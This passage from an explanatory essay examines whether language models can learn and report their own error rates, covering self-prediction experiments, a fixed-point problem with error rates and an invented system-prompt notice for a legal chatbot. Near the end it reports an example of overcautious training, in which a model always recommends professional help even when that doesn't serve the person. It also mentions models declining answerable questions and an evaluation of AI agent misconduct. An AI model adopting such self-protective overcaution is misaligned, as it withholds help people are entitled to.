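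They do show how much the type of question matters. For the exam, predictions from a model's own results in other subjects correlated at only +0.10 with its accuracy, while predictions from other models' average results in the same subjects reached +0.83. Other models' results in a subject, including predecessors' results, are therefore a better first guide to whether a new model will do badly in it than the new model's results in different subjects. Old error reports can help with this if they break results down by subject, but they don't help predict overall accuracy, which can change a lot from one version to the next.

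Blandfort and Pawar also had models act out new scenarios written to resemble the ones in each evaluation. These were fresh measurements of the right version, yet on average they correlated at only +0.14 with its behaviour in the original evaluation. The correlation was much higher, at +0.56, for the evaluation of serious misconduct by AI agents. Letting the scenario writer see the original questions did not improve the average, which was +0.11. A test that merely resembles the passenger's question may therefore fail the third condition.

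The researchers suggest that a system able to look up its own behavioural record could describe itself accurately without introspection. The model would also have to use that record when asked about itself. Claude Sonnet 5 answered a question about its record of misusing forbidden tools when its reasoning mode was on, but refused when it was off.

### Training a model on its own behaviour

A record in the conversation is gone when the conversation ends, but what a model learns in training can last longer. Willison recounts that in late 2025 Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to write out a 14,000-token document about Claude's character that wasn't in its system prompt. Ten more attempts gave almost exactly the same text. Askell then confirmed that Anthropic had trained Claude on a real document of this kind, an early form of the constitution. Presumably a developer could teach a model its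 own test results the same way.

Training a model on measurements of its behaviour changes its weights, so the measurements describe the old version. Blandfort and Pawar ran into this problem with four open models. They recorded how often each model answered yes to various kinds of question, then trained it to predict those rates from examples. Afterwards they measured its behaviour again. The table shows how well each model predicted its own tendency to agree on 40 kinds of question left out of its training.

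| Model | Before training | After training, compared with its new behaviour | After training, compared with its old behaviour | How far its behaviour moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.46 | +0.93 | +0.74 | 0.27 |
| Gemma-4-31B | +0.76 | +0.95 | +0.94 | 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | +0.76 | +0.85 | +0.95 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.17 | +0.72 | +0.71 | 0.04 |

All four models became better at predicting their own behaviour. Gemma's behaviour hardly changed, so its predictions fitted the old and new versions about equally well. Qwen's predictions fitted the old version better, so it had partly learned to describe its earlier behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar say the same of Llama, whose behaviour changed the most, but by these figures Llama's predictions fitted its new behaviour better than its old. Perhaps the training moved Llama's behaviour towards its predictions.

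The new knowledge was also narrow. The same training didn't consistently make the models better at describing their own accuracy in exam subjects, which was the test closest to measuring an error rate. Gemma's score on that test fell from +0.23 to +0.20, and DeepSeek's fell from −0.13 to −0.28.

On the evaluation of demographic bias, the score for Gemma's self-reports rose from 0.00 to +0.41. The training had also made Gemma more like other models, so their average behaviour predicted Gemma's behaviour better than before, by 0.12. Only the remaining 0.29 counts as a gain in knowledge specific to Gemma.

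One variant left out everything that models have in common. The researchers asked the model how many more or fewer times it would answer yes than a typical model would, and trained it on answers such as −17. A report about AI in general can't contain this information. This training raised Gemma's specific gain on the bias evaluation to 0.40, but DeepSeek's was slightly below zero.

In a further test, the researchers used Binder and colleagues' method to train models to predict features of their next response to a single prompt. Llama's accuracy on new categories of prompt rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the score for its self-reports about how it behaves across many situations barely changed, from +0.18 to +0.19. A developer who trains a model to report its error rate on treaties therefore shouldn't expect it to report its error rate on contracts accurately.

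### The fixed-point problem

Even without any side effects from training, a true figure can become false when a model acts on it. Consider an invented model that becomes more cautious the worse it thinks it is. If someone tells it that its error rate is r, its error rate becomes

0.20 − 0.5r

Suppose a model errs on 20% of questions before anyone tells it its error rate. A developer measures the rate and tells the model, which then checks its answers more carefully and errs on 10%. The developer tests it again and tells it the new rate. The model then checks less carefully and errs on 15%.

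| Error rate the model learns | Error rate it then has |
|---|---|
| 20% | 10% |
| 10% | 15% |
| 15% | 12.5% |
| 12.5% | 13.75% |
| 13.3% | 13.3% |

The developer reported an accurate measurement each time, but each report became false once the model received it. The only figure that stays true is the one that the model's reaction leaves unchanged, called a fixed point. Setting r equal to 0.20 − 0.5r gives 1.5r = 0.20, so r is about 13.3%.

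In this example, repeated testing converges on 13.3%, because each round halves the distance to it. A model that reacted more strongly, with an error rate of 0.30 − 1.2r, would never settle. Telling it 20% would lower its error rate to 6%, telling it 6% would raise the rate to about 23%, and the swings would keep growing. This model also has a fixed point, at about 13.6%, but the developer would have to find it by trying several figures and measuring the result of each.

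The problem hardly matters if a model reacts only weakly to the figure it learns. If the error rate became 0.20 − 0.05r, a model that learned "20%" would err on 19% of questions. A test of 1,000 questions would probably miss that change, because its margin of error is about ±2.5 points. Nobody knows how strongly real models react to figures like these. In the programming jobs, GPT-4.1 barely responded to its own failures, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet responded a lot.

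A fall in errors may also have drawbacks. The hypothetical model could reach a 10% error rate by looking more things up, or by declining questions it would have answered correctly.

Blandfort and Pawar propose dealing with the problem by repeating the training. A developer would train the original model on the latest version's measured behaviour, test the result, and start again from the original with the new measurements, until the description matched the behaviour. They report that Gemma's description and behaviour nearly matched after one round.

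A system prompt makes this easier, because the developer can change the stated error rate without changing the weights, and can test the model with that figure in the prompt. If the aim is only to inform the passenger, the app could show the error rate beside the answer, where the model never sees it and its behavior isn't affected.

### Learning which questions to attempt

A model can also learn to recognise questions it is likely to get wrong, without learning an error rate. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026), Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues trained six small open models to decide whether to attempt a question or pass it to a stronger system.

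They had each model try every training question five times and marked the question as one it could or couldn't solve. They trained some copies with reinforcement learning, rewarding decisions that matched the marks, and trained others to reproduce the marks directly. They then had every trained model attempt the test questions again and judged its decisions by what it could solve after training, so a decision that matched only its earlier abilities earned no credit.

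The score for these decisions runs from 0 to 1 and weights both choices equally, so a model that attempts everything does badly. On mathematics, Qwen3-4B scored 0.51 before training and 0.80 after reinforcement learning. The copy that reproduced the marks scored 0.41 and kept only 13% of its original ability to solve the problems. Across the six models, reinforcement learning left mathematical ability essentially unchanged on average, while direct training on the marks reduced it to about a third.

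As the copy of Qwen3-4B trained directly on the marks got worse at science questions, it matched the marks more and more closely, so it was learning to describe the original model rather than the weaker one it was becoming. Qwen2.5's predictions had the same problem in a less extreme form.

Another comparison shows that this skill is different from knowing an error rate. One copy of Qwen3-4B, trained on explanations by a stronger model, chose to attempt 82.4% of the mathematics questions and could solve 81.8%, so the share it attempted closely matched its overall success rate. But its individual decisions were right only 79.0% of the time, less than the 81.8% it would have reached by attempting every question. The copy trained with reinforcement learning made the right decision 87.8% of the time.

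Yang and colleagues report that the skill transferred to the other subjects and datasets they tried. The gains were smaller in science, where Qwen3-14B rose only from 0.45 to 0.57 and one of the simpler methods reached 0.61. All the models had 14 billion parameters or fewer, and all the questions had answers that a program could check. We can only guess whether a large commercial model could learn to do this for legal questions.

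The definition of "can solve" was also generous. In mathematics, one right answer in five attempts was enough. A model that gets a question right only 20% of the time has a 67% chance of meeting that standard, so a decision to attempt the question would often count as correct even though the single answer a passenger gets would probably be wrong.

Some methods gave part of the benefit without retraining the model. Checking whether five sampled answers agreed scored 0.78 for Qwen3-4B in mathematics, close to the 0.80 from reinforcement learning, but required the model to write five full answers. A separate classifier scored 0.71 in a comparison where reinforcement learning averaged 0.85.

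The source of the reward matters a great deal. *KnowRL* (Kale and Dhami, 2025) also used reinforcement learning, but never checked whether the model could do a task. The model generated tasks, judged eight times whether each was feasible for it, and got a higher reward the more those judgements agreed. After 30 rounds, the share of its own tasks that a model judged consistently rose from 34% to 43% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 39% to 48% for Qwen-2.5-7B. The paper's headline gain of 28% is the relative increase for Llama.

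A model's answers can be consistent but wrong. If it has learned from old articles that chatbots can't search the web, it may judge a search task infeasible eight times out of eight and receive the full reward, even if it has a search tool. Rewarding consistency could therefore make a belief about earlier chatbots more stable. Kale and Dhami also had to filter out tasks that the models had made too simple or too complicated, apparently because such tasks were easier to judge consistently.

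In an outside check on a set of answerable and unanswerable questions, Llama's score rose from 56 to 63 out of 100 and Qwen's from 62 to 68. But the same questions count as answerable for every model, so the improvement isn't evidence that either model learned anything specific to itself.

### A notice for an invented model

The system prompt seems the most practical place to put a measured error rate. Suppose a developer is about to release a chatbot called Larkin 3.2 and hires an outside company, Hale Testing, to measure how often its legal answers are wrong. The table compares a stock warning with a notice the developer could put in Larkin's system prompt.

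| What the model needs | Stock warning | Notice |
|---|---|---|
| This version | "AI can make mistakes." | "You are Larkin 3.2, build of 14 November 2026." |
| This set-up | Nothing | "You have the legal search tool and the standard instructions." |
| This type of question | "Please check important information." | "You get about 2% of questions about time limits in transport treaties wrong. When the search tool is down, you get about 11% wrong." |
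| A source it can trust | Nothing | "Hale Testing measured both rates, each on 1,000 new questions. Your developer put this notice here." |
| Still true once the model has it | Nothing | "The testers kept this notice in place during the tests." |

The last line takes care, because the notice has to contain a figure before the final test has produced one. Hale might start with a draft that gives an error rate of 5%. With that draft in its prompt, Larkin gets 17 of 1,000 questions wrong. The developer changes the notice to "about 2%", and Hale tests Larkin again on 1,000 new questions. This time it gets 24 wrong, which puts its error rate between roughly 1.6% and 3.5%. The notice is still true, so the developer can stop. If Larkin had got 60 wrong, the developer would have had to try another figure. Hale would repeat the process with the search tool switched off.

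When the airline passenger asks how long he has to sue, Larkin can look up the Montreal Convention, answer "two years" and leave out the remark about AI inventing legal rules. If the search tool is down, the measurements give it reason to be less sure and to tell the passenger to check. If he asks about a contract instead, the notice doesn't cover the question, and Larkin should not apply the 2% figure to it. The stock warning would be the same in all three cases.

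The developer could instead train Larkin to end every legal answer with the stock warning, but Larkin might learn a broader lesson from that training. Anthropic gives the example of a model trained to always recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional, even when this doesn't serve the person. Such a model might learn that it is the kind of entity that cares more about covering itself than about helping the person.

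The notice will go out of date. A new build, a different search tool or a rewritten prompt could change the error rate, and the developer would have to remove the notice until Hale retested Larkin. If the developer publishes its prompts, the notice will probably also end up in Larkin 4's pretraining data. It would then describe a predecessor, but it would include the build, the tools and the type of question, which are the details needed to judge how much the old figure should count for Larkin 4.
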